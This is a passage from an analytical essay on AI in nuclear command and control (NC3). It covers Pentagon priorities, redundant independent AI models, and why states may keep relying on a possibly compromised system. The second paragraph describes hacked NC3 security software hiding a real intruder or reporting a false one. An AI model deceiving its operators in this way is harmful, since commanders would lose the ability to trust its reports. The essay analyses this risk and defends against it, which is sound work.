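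The United States, at least, does not seem to be rushing to put AI at the centre of its nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, reassessed their earlier warnings in June and found that this work was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also saw modest progress towards agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, citing the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi.

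For now, then, doubt about AI is more likely to arise in a conventional war than in the nuclear launch system itself. But Scharre and Depp mention that one nuclear use is moving ahead: AI that helps protect NC3 from hackers. If an enemy compromised that software, the software could hide a real intruder or report one that didn't exist, and commanders would be unsure whether to believe the system meant to tell them if NC3 had been hacked.

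In 2024 Depp and Scharre suggested using two independent AI systems, trained on different data, wherever AI supports nuclear operations. The United States already tries to confirm a missile attack with two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar. If each model had a 0.85% chance of being compromised and the risks were independent, there would be about a 1 in 14,000 chance that both were compromised. But if the two models disagreed, officers would have to work out which one to trust.

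### Doubt before adoption and doubt after it

Before a state adopts a system, doubt mainly causes delay. The state can run more tests, buy from someone else or leave the decision to people, and none of these threatens a rival. Once the state depends on the system and a crisis has begun, the same doubt may lead it to strike early or to give machines more authority.

A state will also tolerate more doubt about a system it already uses. In the earlier example, a system brought a gain of 1 but could cause a loss of 50, so the state should have refused to adopt it if the chance of compromise was above 2%. Suppose the state adopts the system and lets its old planning staff go, so that switching the system off in a crisis would cause a loss of 5. It should now keep using the system unless the chance of compromise is above 10%. If the chance is 4%, the state should therefore keep using a system that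 it should have refused to adopt.

Doubt is also likely to grow in a crisis, the worst time for it. The enemy then has more reason to break in, and security staff look harder for intruders, so they may find one that has been there for years.

A state can switch a system off more easily if it keeps people trained to work without it. Schneider recommends preparing for manual operation and teaching operators where their systems are weak, so that they can distrust one part and still trust the rest. If regular practice cut the loss caused by switching off from 5 to 1.5, the state in the example should switch off once the chance of compromise passed 3%. The American exercises that the Defense Science Board studied gave troops little such practice.
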